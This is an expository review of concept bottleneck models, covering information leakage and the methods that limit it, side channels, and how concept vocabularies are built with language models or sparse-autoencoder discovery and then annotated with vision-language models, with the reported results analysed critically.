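The test counts a rejected image as a random guess, so the low figure mostly reflects how often the model rejected images. Rejection also does not prevent leakage in familiar images. A song sparrow would be accepted if the training data contained song sparrows, and because each class has its own centre, two striped species can still get different "striped chest" scores. Marconato and colleagues (2023) add that GlanceNets need a moderate number of concept labels.

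### Why an ordinary CBM sets no limit

A CBM limits how many concept scores reach the label predictor, but not how much information each score holds. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that the concept loss only requires each score to predict its concept. In the worst case, a score could encode the whole image and still meet that requirement.

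Their minimal CBM adds the missing restriction. For a concept $c_j$ with score $z_j$, training also reduces $I(z_j; x \mid c_j)$, the information that the score holds about the image beyond the concept's true value. It does this with a penalty,

$$\gamma\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_j \mid x)\,\|\,q(z_j \mid c_j)\big)$$

where $q$ predicts the score from the concept label alone. For yes/no concepts, $q$ has a fixed centre of +3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score, and the penalty then comes to $\gamma$ times half the squared distance from the centre.

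In the earlier sparrow example, "striped chest" scored 0.93 for the Savannah sparrow and 0.71 for the song sparrow, or 2.59 and 0.90 on the unbounded scale. With $\gamma = 1$, the penalties are 0.09 and 2.21, compared with 0.07 and 0.34 under the ordinary concept loss. The noise makes smaller gaps less useful for prediction. Scores of 0.93 and 0.92 differ by 0.14 on the unbounded scale, so a label predictor given one noisy score would identify the right sparrow only about 53% of the time, however much weight it gives that score.

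Almudévar and colleagues withheld some of the relevant factors for each task from the vocabulary and measured how much information about them the scores contained. The leakage columns give the share of uncertainty about the withheld factors that the scores removed when the true concepts were already known. "Minimal" is the version with the strongest penalty. MPI3D contains rendered scenes with a robotic arm, CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in 10 categories, and AwA2 contains photographs of animals.

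| Dataset | Leakage, CBM | Leakage, minimal | Task accuracy, CBM | Task accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

For Shapes3d and MPI3D, the task was to name an object's shape from concepts that carry little information about shape. The ordinary CBM's near-perfect accuracy on this task came mostly from leakage, and its explanations would not have revealed this. The penalty removed much less leakage on photographs, especially on CIFAR-10, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult for varied images. Concept accuracy barely changed, falling from 96.3% to 95.8% on CUB.

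In the same experiments, yes/no concepts prevented the label predictor from using extra information about the withheld factors, but did not remove that information from the underlying scores. On MPI3D, the scores of the hard model with sequential concepts revealed as much about the withheld factors as an ordinary CBM's (28.2%), but the model's task accuracy was only 24.2%.

### Leakage control in a CLIP-based model

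*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* targets only the extra information that a score carries about the label. Its model, f-CBM, encodes an image together with a text using CLIP and estimates concepts from the result. The added loss squares the concepts-task leakage measure instead of cutting it off at zero, so it also penalises a score that holds less information about the label than the true concept does. f-CBM estimates this information from smooth curves fitted to the scores, so small changes in a score change the loss and the model can learn from it.

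f-CBM's other change is to the label predictor. A linear layer can't represent a concept that matters up to a point and then stops mattering, and joint training may distort the concept scores to make up for this. f-CBM instead learns a curve for each pair of concept and class and adds up the values, so a user can still see what each concept contributed.

On news articles in four categories, the curves cut concept error by 51% and task leakage by 30%, and the leakage loss cut task leakage by 73%. Early in training, for example, the scores for "athletic performance" differed between articles on food, music and technology, although the concept gives no reason for a difference. Later these differences almost disappeared. With the smaller of two CLIP models, f-CBM classified 97.7% of the articles correctly and had a leakage score of 0.005. An independently trained CBM had 97.3% accuracy and a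 leakage score of 0.027, and a model without concepts had 98.5% accuracy. f-CBM was the only model whose accuracy consistently rose as the researchers corrected concepts.

The concept labels for the news articles came from models rather than people. A language model listed the concepts, and CLIP and a text model scored how similar each article was to each concept. Low leakage therefore means that f-CBM's scores contain little information about the category beyond what is in those similarity scores. If the similarity score for "athletic performance" also responds to stadiums, the leakage measure counts stadiums as part of the concept.

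The bird test is weaker still, because it used only 15 species and paired each photograph with a text generated from the bird's attribute labels. On this test, f-CBM was much more accurate than the independent CBM (79.3% against 66.2%) but well below the 91.3% that CLIP reached without concepts. With the larger CLIP model, the independent CBM leaked less than f-CBM (0.025 against 0.045), which contradicts the paper's summary.

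### The case for leakage

Almudévar and colleagues say that a fall in task accuracy should not count against a minimal CBM, because it shows that the model relies less on information outside its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga considers it impractical to accept this loss. Real vocabularies are rarely complete, so $I(Y; X \mid C)$, the information about the label $Y$ that the image $X$ adds to the true concepts $C$, is rarely close to zero. Without the concept "scales", for example, a model may be unable to recognise reptiles. People can't list in advance everything a future task will need. He argues that vocabularies drawn from language models are incomplete too, since CBMs built on them are still less accurate than ordinary networks. He also cites user studies in which people put accuracy ahead of interpretability. If the model has to be accurate, the missing information must somehow reach the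 label predictor.

He grants that leakage may help a model exploit coincidences in the data, though he sees this as a problem with neural networks in general. He objects to the claim that leakage necessarily makes a model uninterpretable, which he says nobody can test without first defining interpretability.

The leakage he calls benign meets two conditions. The representation of each concept, $\hat{C}_i$, must split into a part $\bar{C}_i$ that an intervention changes and a residual $R_i$ that it leaves alone. Writing $R$ for all the residuals together and $-i$ for "all concepts except $i$", he requires

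$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

$$I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

The first condition, sufficiency, requires the residuals to hold all the information about the label that is in the image but not in the vocabulary. The second, localisation, requires a concept's information about the label to be in the part that an intervention changes.

To encourage both, he adds a term to the usual training loss:

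$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)), y\big)\big]$$

This is the label loss after replacing every predicted concept with its true value. The concepts then provide all the information they can about the label, so only the residuals can lower the loss further. If interventions do not change the residuals and the label predictor is flexible enough, the lowest achievable loss is $H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C)$. Training cannot change $H(Y \mid C)$, so minimising the loss maximises $I(Y; R \mid C)$, the information the residuals add about the label beyond what the concepts provide.

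That proof covers sufficiency but assumes localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localisation follows because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a concept where interventions place it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. As evidence, he trained an ordinary network with no concept loss, overwriting 22 of its units with true concept values during training. The units came to predict those concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, and correcting their values improved the network's accuracy.

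His main experiment used the version of CUB with 22 concepts. A hybrid CBM with 500 unnamed units, trained with the new term, identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independent CBM. Its concept AUC was almost the same (0.937 against 0.939), and it gained more from corrections. Of the five bottleneck units with the largest weights for each species, the two models shared 4.3 on average, about as many as two independent CBMs that differed only in their random starting points. A hybrid trained without the new term shared 2.0 with the independent CBM.

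The accuracy results are a strong argument against banning leakage outright. The comparison of weights is less convincing, because 500 small weights can together matter more than five large ones. The gap in accuracy means the hybrid was right on at least a quarter of the photographs where the concept-only model was wrong, so the unnamed units probably decided many of the hybrid's answers.

The new term trains the model for the case in which every concept is correct, and Verghese and colleagues found that correcting only some concepts still often increased the loss in these models. The term also works less well when corrections overwrite the leaked information. On an animal dataset, using nine of its 85 concepts, joint CBMs trained with the term began with higher accuracy than independent ones but lost accuracy as people corrected concepts. The evidence best supports allowing leakage that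 stays outside the values people read and correct.

### One missing concept in three models

Suppose the vocabulary for Savannah and song sparrows contains only "striped chest" and omits the yellow eyebrow that distinguishes them. The two species are equally common, and both have striped chests. The table shows how three models would treat a photograph of a song sparrow. The leaky model uses the scores and weights from the earlier example, and the side channel's contribution is a made-up number of the same size.

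| Model | What the user sees | Probability of "Savannah" | After setting "striped chest" to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky concept | striped chest: 0.71 | 1.2% | 99.9% |
| Yes/no concept only | striped chest: yes | 50% | 50% |
| Yes/no concept with a side channel | striped chest: yes; unnamed evidence: −4.4 | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The leaky model's score of 0.71 is low because the bird has no yellow eyebrow. A user would reasonably take it to mean that the stripes are faint or the model is uncertain, and conclude that bolder stripes make a bird a Savannah sparrow. The user might then wrongly expect the model to classify a boldly striped song sparrow as a Savannah, or to have trouble identifying a faintly striped Savannah.

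This makes the interpretability objection testable, as Espinosa Zarlenga asks. Researchers can show people the explanations and ask them to predict the model's answer for a new bird. In reply to a similar concern, he says that no CBM with an incomplete vocabulary can fully explain its predictions. That isn't quite true of the yes/no model. Its concept fully explains its answer, which is a coin toss, and the user can see that the vocabulary is inadequate.

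The side channel keeps the accuracy and avoids the misreading. The user knows that something other than stripes decided the answer, and can correct the stripes without harming the prediction. But the user doesn't know whether the unnamed evidence is the eyebrow or the bird's surroundings.

### Checking what a side channel does

Labelling a side channel "unnamed" doesn't limit what it encodes. The channel may duplicate the named concepts, which the label predictor may then ignore. The model may also rely on the channel for labels that the concepts already determine. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) gives the example of a label that is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts determine the label, but a linear label predictor can't represent this rule, so the model can't be accurate without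 the side channel.

They measure this reliance by running the model twice, once normally and once with the side channel's values made independent of the image. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the two answers agree. In the sparrow example it would be about 50%, because without the side channel the model would give the same answer for every bird. With 1,000 test images, the bound they use gives a 95% confidence margin of about 4 percentage points on either side of the measured score, although they state it as 2.

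Debot and Marra found that existing side-channel models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the channel. Adding a penalty for disagreement between the two runs reduced this reliance and made interventions more effective. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead uses dropout, randomly switching off the side channel during training so that the model learns to use it less. Accuracy stayed nearly the same with up to 55% of the concepts removed, but with little dropout, the model lost its interpretability when about 40% were missing. On images of clothing, the side channel's output varied for "shirt" and "ankle boot", which the concepts described incompletely, and stayed almost constant for "trouser" and "dress", which they described fully.

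Penalising the side channel can push leakage into the concept scores if nothing restricts them. The sparrow model could satisfy Debot and Marra's penalty by moving the eyebrow information back into "striped chest", and the two runs would then agree perfectly. Their measure assumes developers have already dealt with leakage in the concepts. A side channel therefore works best alongside a limit on the concept scores, a combination Almudévar and colleagues propose as future work for minimal CBMs.

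Even then, leaving a concept unnamed can affect the named ones. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) imagine a traveller who knows only the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving towards one pole means moving away from the other, but going underground shortens both distances, which makes no sense to someone without the concept of depth. They call a missing concept frustrating when it contradicts the relation between known concepts in this way.

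In 600 artificial datasets, CBMs predicted both labels and concepts less accurately when the missing concept was frustrating than when it reinforced the known relations. An ordinary network did equally well in both cases, so the task had not become harder. Parisini and colleagues trained a CBM to separate gulls from terns in photographs using "white upperparts" and "gull-like shape". Adding "solid wing pattern" reduced their measure of frustration between the first two concepts. The effect was barely significant ($p = 0.049$), and they did not test whether people understood the model better. The result suggests that naming a missing concept can improve the other concepts too, which a side channel is not designed to do.

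## Building the list of concepts with language models or by discovery

Leakage helps a model most when its concept list lacks something the task needs, and writing a more complete list usually takes an expert. Developers without an expert can ask a language model what distinguishes the classes, or they can look for patterns that a VLM already responds to and name them afterwards. A language model may suggest concepts that can't be seen in photographs. Starting from the VLM's patterns avoids this problem, but the names given to them may be wrong.

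### Asking a language model for concepts

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used three prompts for every class in a dataset to ask GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, for the most important features for recognising the class, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Each prompt included two worked examples to show the format. For "scuba diver", GPT-3's answers included "flippers" and "a diving tank". Because its answers vary, the researchers ran each prompt twice and pooled the results.

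The pooled list is noisy, so it goes through five filters. The table shows how the filters changed the list for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in 10 categories. That list began with 177 phrases.

| Filter | Removes a phrase if | Phrases left | Examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | it has more than 30 characters | 174 | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" |
| Class names | its similarity to a class name exceeds 0.85 | 164 | "a plane", "animal", "truck driver" |
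| Duplicates | its similarity to another phrase on the list exceeds 0.9 | 154 | "4 wheels", "the ocean" |
| Absence from the data | its five highest CLIP scores on training images average below 0.25 | 147 | "a mechanic", "legs", "passengers" |
| Poor learning | the trained concept's scores match CLIP's scores too weakly (below 0.45) | 142 | "a bed", "a house", "a wheel" |

The second filter prevents explanations such as "this is a cat because it is a cat". This filter and the duplicate filter compare phrases using CLIP's text encoder and a separate sentence-comparison model. The cut-off for treating a concept as absent from the data varies by dataset (0.26 for CUB and 0.28 for ImageNet and Places365), and Oikarinen and colleagues chose the cut-offs mainly by trial and error.

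The last two filters test how CLIP responds to a phrase, which does not always match what is in the pictures. The filter for concepts absent from the data removed "legs", even though CIFAR-10 contains many horses and deer. The final filter removed "a wheel" but kept "four wheels", which became one of the most important concepts for recognising cars.

Filtering hardly affects accuracy, but it changes the explanations. The CIFAR-10 model classified 86.3% of images correctly with all the filters and 86.6% with none. Without filters, the three concepts with the largest weights for "automobile" were "cars", "car" and "a car", whereas with filters the largest weights were for "four wheels" and "a steering wheel". Filtering also cut the ImageNet list from 9,087 phrases to 4,380, which made training feasible.

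The list also depends on chance. When Oikarinen and colleagues regenerated the ImageNet concept list, accuracy was almost unchanged (71.9%), but the explanations for the same photograph sometimes used different concepts or weights. Each explanation could accurately describe its own model, but there is no special reason to consider either list the right one.

GPT-3's knowledge mattered for specialised classes. On CUB, a vocabulary from GPT-3 gave an accuracy of 74.3%, while one from ConceptNet, a database of links between everyday words and phrases, gave only 2.2%. This was because ConceptNet has nothing useful on birds such as the groove-billed ani.

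Later work has kept much the same procedure with newer models. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) used GPT-4o, a multimodal OpenAI model, to write a vocabulary for chest x-rays that had no concept labels. It then removed phrases longer than 50 characters and those whose best match among the training images scored below 0.2, as measured by CXR-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on medical images. Oikarinen and colleagues had acknowledged that their method works best where CLIP works well and may do poorly on medical images, a limitation that using CXR-CLIP addresses. The newer language model may suggest better concepts, but a CLIP-type model is still used to determine which of them are visible.

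### Choosing from hundreds of phrases per class

*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou et al., 2022) generates many more candidate concepts and then selects from them. Its method, LaBo, asks GPT-3 to describe each class's appearance, colour, pattern and shape until it has 500 sentences per class. A smaller language model splits these sentences into short phrases, turning "The hen is brown and has a white chest" into "brown" and "white chest". LaBo then removes class names, so "leaves of the orange dahlia are long and narrow" becomes "leaves of the flower are long and narrow".

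GPT-3 can generate descriptions for the wrong meaning of a class name. For the flower called bird of paradise, it generated descriptions of birds. Adding the word "flower" to the prompt fixed many such cases, but GPT-3 still generated sentences about the computer device for ImageNet's "mouse" class, which Yang and colleagues say is the animal.

For each class $y$, LaBo selects a set $C_y$ of, by default, 50 phrases from the candidates $S_y$. It looks for the set that maximises

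$$F(C_y) = \alpha \sum_{c \in C_y} D(c) + \beta \sum_{u \in S_y} \max_{c \in C_y} \phi(u, c)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two parts. The second part measures coverage. For every candidate $u$, it finds the most similar selected phrase and adds their similarity $\phi$, the cosine similarity of the two phrases in CLIP's text encoder. Fifty ways of saying "black cap" would give poor coverage, because the candidates about wings and beaks would have no close match.

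The first part measures discriminability, or how strongly a phrase points to a few classes. LaBo averages the phrase's CLIP scores over the training images of each class and divides each average by the total, which gives shares $p(y' \mid c)$ that add up to 1. Then

$$D(c) = \sum_{y'} p(y' \mid c) \log p(y' \mid c)$$

With two classes, a phrase that matches both equally has $D = -0.693$, and one with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 has a better score of $D = -0.33$. Actual CLIP averages tend to be much closer together. For example, averages of 0.25 and 0.20 give $D = -0.687$, barely better than an equal match, so $\alpha$ has to be very large for $D$ to matter.

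LaBo builds the set by repeatedly adding the phrase that raises $F$ most. A phrase adds less coverage when the set already contains similar ones, so the final set's $F$ is always within a fixed factor of the maximum.

$D$ doesn't depend on the class for which LaBo is selecting concepts, so a phrase suggested for horses can score well because it points clearly to trucks. This may explain why "large bed in the back for carrying cargo" was one of the three concepts with the largest weights for "horse" in LaBo's CIFAR-10 model.

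Selecting phrases carefully helps most when there are few labelled images. With one training image per class, it raised average accuracy over 11 datasets from 59.2% for randomly selected phrases to 63.0%. With all the training images, it raised accuracy only from 85.1% to 85.7%. The size of the language model also mattered most with few images. On ImageNet with one image per class, accuracy was 51.1% with the largest GPT-3 model and 43.1% with a model that had about 1/65 as many parameters. With all the training images, accuracy was 84.0% with either model. A developer with many images therefore can't use accuracy to tell whether the phrases are good.

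### What gets through the filters

Debole and colleagues found invalid concepts in the filtered CUB vocabularies of all three methods they examined, including VLG-CBM, which uses an object detector to check whether concepts are present. The table combines some of their examples with concepts that Yang and colleagues list as having one of the three largest weights for a class.

| Concept | Class or dataset | Method | Assessment |
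|---|---|---|---|
| "black-and-white striped fur" | badger | LaBo | visible and true |
| "small white bird with a black cap" | Arctic tern | LaBo | visible and true |
| "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia" | Arctic tern | LaBo | not visible |
| "generally not painful" | dermatofibroma, a skin growth | LaBo | not visible |
| "a loud, harsh cry" | CUB | Label-free CBM | not visible |
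| "scientific name for the flower is taraxacum officinal" | Barberton daisy | LaBo | not visible, and false (it is the dandelion's) |
| "a Mohs hardness of 10" | CUB | Label-free CBM | irrelevant (it describes diamond) |
| "a trackpad or mouse" | CUB | VLG-CBM | irrelevant |

Some lists contain contradictory concepts. The top three for the horned lark include a white horn on each side of the head and a black horn on each side of the head.

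A non-visual phrase can pass a CLIP filter because CLIP learned from captions. If captions of crows often mention their calls, CLIP may give "a loud, harsh cry" a high score on a photograph of a crow. The score might help identify the bird, but users can't check it against the picture, so they have no basis for correcting it. An explanation that cites the cry would only indicate that the bird looks like a crow.

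Yang and colleagues paid online raters to assess the five highest-weighted concepts for a sample of classes from each dataset. On average, the raters judged 4.8% of the concepts non-visual and 8.0% nonsensical, and said 10.2% contained words they didn't know. These figures support the paper's claim that most of the concepts are understandable.

Two other measures were much worse. On average, raters agreed that a concept described only 24.0% of the photographs of its own class, and only 14.1% of the 10 images that CLIP scored highest for it. For randomly selected phrases, the second figure was 22.5%. The selection that improved accuracy therefore favoured phrases that people saw less often in the images. Yang and colleagues suggest that the selected phrases are more specific and so harder for CLIP to match. Low-resolution images may explain some of the poor ratings, but the same pattern appeared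 on CUB's photographs (15.6% for selected phrases and 23.1% for random ones).

### Finding the concepts before naming them

A language model can suggest concepts that CLIP can't detect. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) therefore finds concepts in CLIP before naming them. Its model, DN-CBM, breaks CLIP's image vectors into recurring components and then names each one.

It finds the components with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each image vector as a combination of a few directions from a large collection. If $a$ is CLIP's vector for an image, the autoencoder computes strengths $s$ and a reconstruction $\hat{a}$:

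$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E^\top a), \qquad \hat{a} = W_D^\top s$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each direction is a row $p_j$ of $W_D^\top$'s transpose, so the reconstruction is the sum $\sum_j s_j p_j$. For a photograph of a bridge in fog, it might be 0.8 times one direction plus 0.3 times another, with every other strength at zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert \hat{a} - a \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert s \rVert_1$$

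The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second penalises the total strength, so the network tends to use few directions at a time. Rao and colleagues trained it on the images in CC3M, which contains about three million captioned pictures from the web. They used 8,192 directions for a version of CLIP that represents each image with 1,024 numbers.

Nothing in this loss mentions words. To name a direction, DN-CBM compares it with CLIP's text vectors $E_T(v)$ for the 20,000 most frequent English words and takes the closest:

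$$\text{name}_j = \arg\max_{v} \cos\big(p_j, E_T(v)\big)$$

This works because CLIP puts images and texts in the same space, so a direction that represents fog should lie near the word "fog". A sparse linear label predictor then uses the strengths as concept scores.

The same 8,192 concepts can be used for any dataset. With them, Rao and colleagues' DN-CBM reached 72.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 67.5% for Label-free CBM and 73.3% for a linear classifier applied directly to CLIP's features. On Places365, DN-CBM matched the linear classifier.

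### Testing the names

For a user study, Rao and colleagues picked 15 directions, five each with high, intermediate and low similarity to their assigned word. For each direction, 22 participants saw the 12 images that activated it most, four from each of three datasets. They rated whether the images shared a recognisable concept and whether the word described it. The directions scored higher on both questions than single numbers from CLIP's own image vector. The low-similarity directions scored poorly, which suggests that some of them don't match any concept a person would recognise.

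Fifteen directions are fewer than 0.2% of the total, and the images that activate a direction most strongly are its clearest examples. A direction could pass this test and still activate moderately for many unrelated things.

A second test used SUN Attributes, a collection of scene photographs that people labelled with 102 attributes. Rao and colleagues used those attributes as the possible names for the discovered concepts and measured agreement with the human labels by the Jaccard index, the number of attributes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If a person and the model each list four attributes and share two, the index is 2/6, or 33%. DN-CBM's discovered concepts scored 18.3%, somewhat below the 22.0% from using CLIP to detect each attribute directly, where the concepts are specified in words from the start.

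The best evidence for the names comes from an experiment in which researchers used them to choose which concepts to keep. The training photographs always showed landbirds against land and waterbirds against water, but the backgrounds varied in the test photographs. The model used five concepts per class. When the researchers kept only the concepts with bird names, such as "sparrow" and "gull", and removed others, such as "forest" and "beach", accuracy rose from 82.8% to 89.4%. For landbirds on water, it rose from 71.3% to 86.6%. Keeping only the concepts without bird names cut overall accuracy to 60.8%. The names were accurate enough to distinguish bird concepts from background concepts, although one of the 10 names, "clic", was unhelpful.

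Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to reproduce the original paper's main findings. Their results supported its central ideas, but less fully than it had reported. Many active directions did not match their names, so explanations that used those names were not faithful. They developed a better way of aligning directions with names. Accuracy fell slightly, but participants in their user study found the resulting concepts significantly more interpretable.

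### What the nearest word guarantees

A search for the nearest word always gives a direction a name, even when every word on the list fits badly. The explanation shows only the chosen word. At most, the name guarantees that no other word on the list is closer.

Rao and colleagues show that a concept's name depends on which terms are in the list. Their autoencoder found separate directions for arch bridges and suspension bridges, and both were named "bridge". When they added more specific terms to the list, each direction got the right name. When they removed "bridge" instead, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a prominent arch bridge and a prominent suspension bridge respectively. The directions had not changed, but a user who read "prague" in an explanation would think the model had recognised a city.

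Some of the names in the ordinary model are also misleading. "Toaster" contributed to the classification of a junkyard, apparently because of its corroded surfaces, and "plane" was active for an airport terminal. In the second example, the problem is in the direction itself, because CLIP has learned to associate planes with terminals and the autoencoder inherits that association. Renaming the direction cannot make it satisfy the no-mixing condition for "plane".

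A partial remedy is to leave a direction unnamed when its best match is weak. Rao and colleagues dropped weak matches when they compared names with human labels in the SUN Attributes test. A longer list of words and phrases would also help, but it can't add a concept that the autoencoder never found. Their autoencoder, trained on CC3M, did not find concepts as fine as birds' body parts. Its concepts could support the explanation that a bird looks like a sparrow, but probably not one based on the Savannah sparrow's chest.

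More recent discovery methods, such as the one in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025), also need no preset list. *AnyBottle* (2026) reduces the number of discovered concepts. It starts with a large pool, such as the directions of a sparse autoencoder, and compares the growing CBM with an unrestricted classifier built on the same features. Each round uses cases where the two disagree to add the concept that best accounts for the CBM's remaining errors. On six image datasets and two text datasets, its vocabularies were smaller than those of other methods that need no concept labels, and its accuracy stayed close to the unrestricted classifier's. A shorter list is easier for a person to check name by name, though a concept chosen for correcting errors may still have the wrong name.

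### Scoring a vocabulary before training

Because accuracy is a weak indicator of whether a vocabulary suits a dataset, *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) proposed a score called goodness of concepts, which can be computed without a trained CBM. It is based on the idea that an image should strongly match a few concepts in a relevant vocabulary, but match irrelevant concepts about equally.

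For image $i$ and concept $k$, let $c_{ik}$ be the VLM's similarity score after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation over the training data. The method turns these scores into shares and computes their entropy:

$$p_{ik} = \frac{e^{c_{ik}}}{\sum_j e^{c_{ij}}}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_k p_{ik} \log p_{ik}$$

The score is the average of $H_i$ over all images, and lower is better. Larger vocabularies tend to have higher entropy, so Tapli and colleagues used only the 100 highest-scoring concepts for each image. The maximum is then $\log 100$, or 4.61, which occurs when all 100 concepts match the image equally. A second version averages the concept scores within each class before computing the entropy and gave similar results.

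*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* compares three vocabularies. The first contains relevant concepts, which came from GPT-3 for ImageNet-100 and Places365 and from the human-labelled attributes for CUB. The second contains words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law, and the third contains random strings of letters such as "gsankm". The main results use the VLM SAIL, and the supplement repeats the test with other VLMs, including CLIP.

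| Dataset | VLM | Relevant | Roman law | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | SAIL | 3.66 | 4.50 | 4.57 |
| Places365 | SAIL | 3.08 | 4.51 | 4.57 |
| CUB | SAIL | 4.31 | 4.49 | 4.55 |
| ImageNet-100 | CLIP | 4.48 | 4.48 | 4.56 |
| Places365 | CLIP | 4.48 | 4.47 | 4.56 |
| CUB | CLIP | 4.46 | 4.42 | 4.54 |

Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of equally strong concepts. With SAIL on ImageNet-100, that number is 39 of the 100 for the relevant concepts, 90 for the Roman law concepts and 96 for random strings. On CUB, the three numbers are much closer together, at 74, 89 and 95.

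This is probably because CUB's attributes apply to so many birds. Most of the 4,751 phrases for ImageNet-100 are irrelevant to any given photograph, so the few that fit stand out. For example, "a creamy sauce" fits carbonara but not a robin. In CUB every photograph shows a bird, and a grey bird may match "grey wing", "grey back" and "grey belly" about equally well. Entropy can then be high even when the matches are correct, so the score penalises an expert vocabulary for describing a bird part by part.

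Vocabulary size also affects the comparison. The CUB vocabulary has 370 concepts and the random one has 2,500 strings. Even if every score came from the same standard normal distribution, the top 100 of 370 would have an entropy of about 4.42 and the top 100 of 2,500 about 4.51. Some of the small gap on CUB could therefore come from size alone.

The choice of VLM matters more. With CLIP, the relevant concepts score barely higher than the Roman law vocabulary on ImageNet-100 and lower on the other two datasets. Across four VLMs and three datasets, the relevant concepts beat random strings every time but beat Roman law in only eight of 12 cases, so the supplement's claim that the score separates them consistently is too strong. Tapli and colleagues do say that developers must assess a vocabulary separately for each VLM.

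Low entropy shows that a vocabulary is selective, but not that it is suitable as an explanation. A list of class names would probably score very well because each image would strongly match one of them, yet Label-free CBM uses filters partly to remove such names. The score also doesn't measure whether a concept is visible or true.

The score may still help remove irrelevant entries from a list. Tapli and colleagues mixed CUB attributes with random strings, which made up a quarter of the list, and removed about 70 concepts one at a time, choosing each to lower the entropy. They report that 17.9% of the removed concepts were random strings, compared with 13.7% when they removed concepts at random. Random removal should give about 25%, so these figures are more likely the percentages of the 123 random strings that were removed, or about 22 strings using the score and 17 at random.

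## Using vision-language models to decide which concepts an image shows

To train a CBM, developers need a vocabulary of concepts and a value for each concept in every training image. CUB has about 5,900 training photographs, so a vocabulary of 112 concepts requires more than 660,000 values. A VLM can supply these values in several ways, which differ in what the VLM produces and what has to run again for each new photograph.

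| Approach | What the VLM produces | What runs on a new photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity used directly | a similarity score for each concept | the VLM's image encoder |
| Similarity as a training target | similarity scores for the training images | the CBM's own network |
| Detection | boxes around concepts in the training images | the CBM's own network |
| Direct questions | yes/no answers about the training images | the CBM's own network |
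| Captions | several descriptions of the image | the captioning model and a text classifier |

### Feeding similarity scores to the label predictor

LaBo doesn't train a concept predictor at all. Each concept score is the dot product of CLIP's vectors for the photograph and the phrase, which equals their cosine similarity if both vectors have length 1. The label predictor then computes a weighted sum of the scores for each class. Yang and colleagues pass the weights through a softmax, so that the weight of concept $c$ for class $y$ is

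$$\sigma(W)_{y,c} = \frac{e^{W_{y,c}}}{\sum_{y'} e^{W_{y',c}}}$$

Every weight in LaBo is positive, and each concept's weights add up to 1 across the classes. Before training, LaBo gives each concept a larger weight for the class that GPT-3 suggested it for. This starting point helps most when there are few training images. With one training image per class, LaBo's average accuracy over 11 datasets was 63.4%, compared with 51.7% for a linear classifier applied directly to CLIP's image vectors. With all the training images, LaBo was slightly less accurate than the linear classifier (85.7% against 87.4%).

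LaBo's explanations are hard to use because each prediction depends on so many concepts. With the default of 50 phrases per class, a model for CUB's 200 species has 10,000 concepts, all of which contribute to every prediction. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) shows a LaBo explanation for a bird photograph in which the five largest contributions are about 0.02 each and the other concepts together contribute 41.25, so the top five account for about 0.2% of the total.

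*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) introduced a similar method, Post-hoc CBM, which adds concepts to a network that has already been trained. It represents each concept as a direction in the network's vector space. Developers who have example images can find this direction by training a linear classifier to separate images with the concept from images without it. The concept's direction, called a concept activation vector, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. If the network is CLIP's image encoder, developers don't need example images, because CLIP's text vector for the concept's name, such as "stripes", can serve as the direction.

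The concept's score measures how far the image vector extends in that direction. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) gives this projection length as

$$\lVert f \rVert_2 \cos\langle w_i, f\rangle$$

where $f$ is the image vector and $w_i$ is the concept vector, scaled to length 1. In the earlier example, an image vector of (3, 4) and a text vector of (4, 3) had a cosine similarity of 0.96. The image vector has length 5, so the projection is 4.8. An image vector of (6, 8) has the same cosine similarity but a projection of 9.6. If developers scale all image vectors to length 1 first, the difference disappears and the scores are the same as LaBo's.

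A version of Post-hoc CBM called PCBM-h adds a side channel, a linear layer that maps the image vector directly to the labels and is trained to correct the concept model's errors. In Yang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, Post-hoc CBM was 56.0% accurate without this layer and 69.9% accurate with it. A linear classifier without concepts reached 70.1%, so the added layer, which doesn't use named concepts, recovered almost all the lost accuracy. LaBo reached 69.1% without such a layer.

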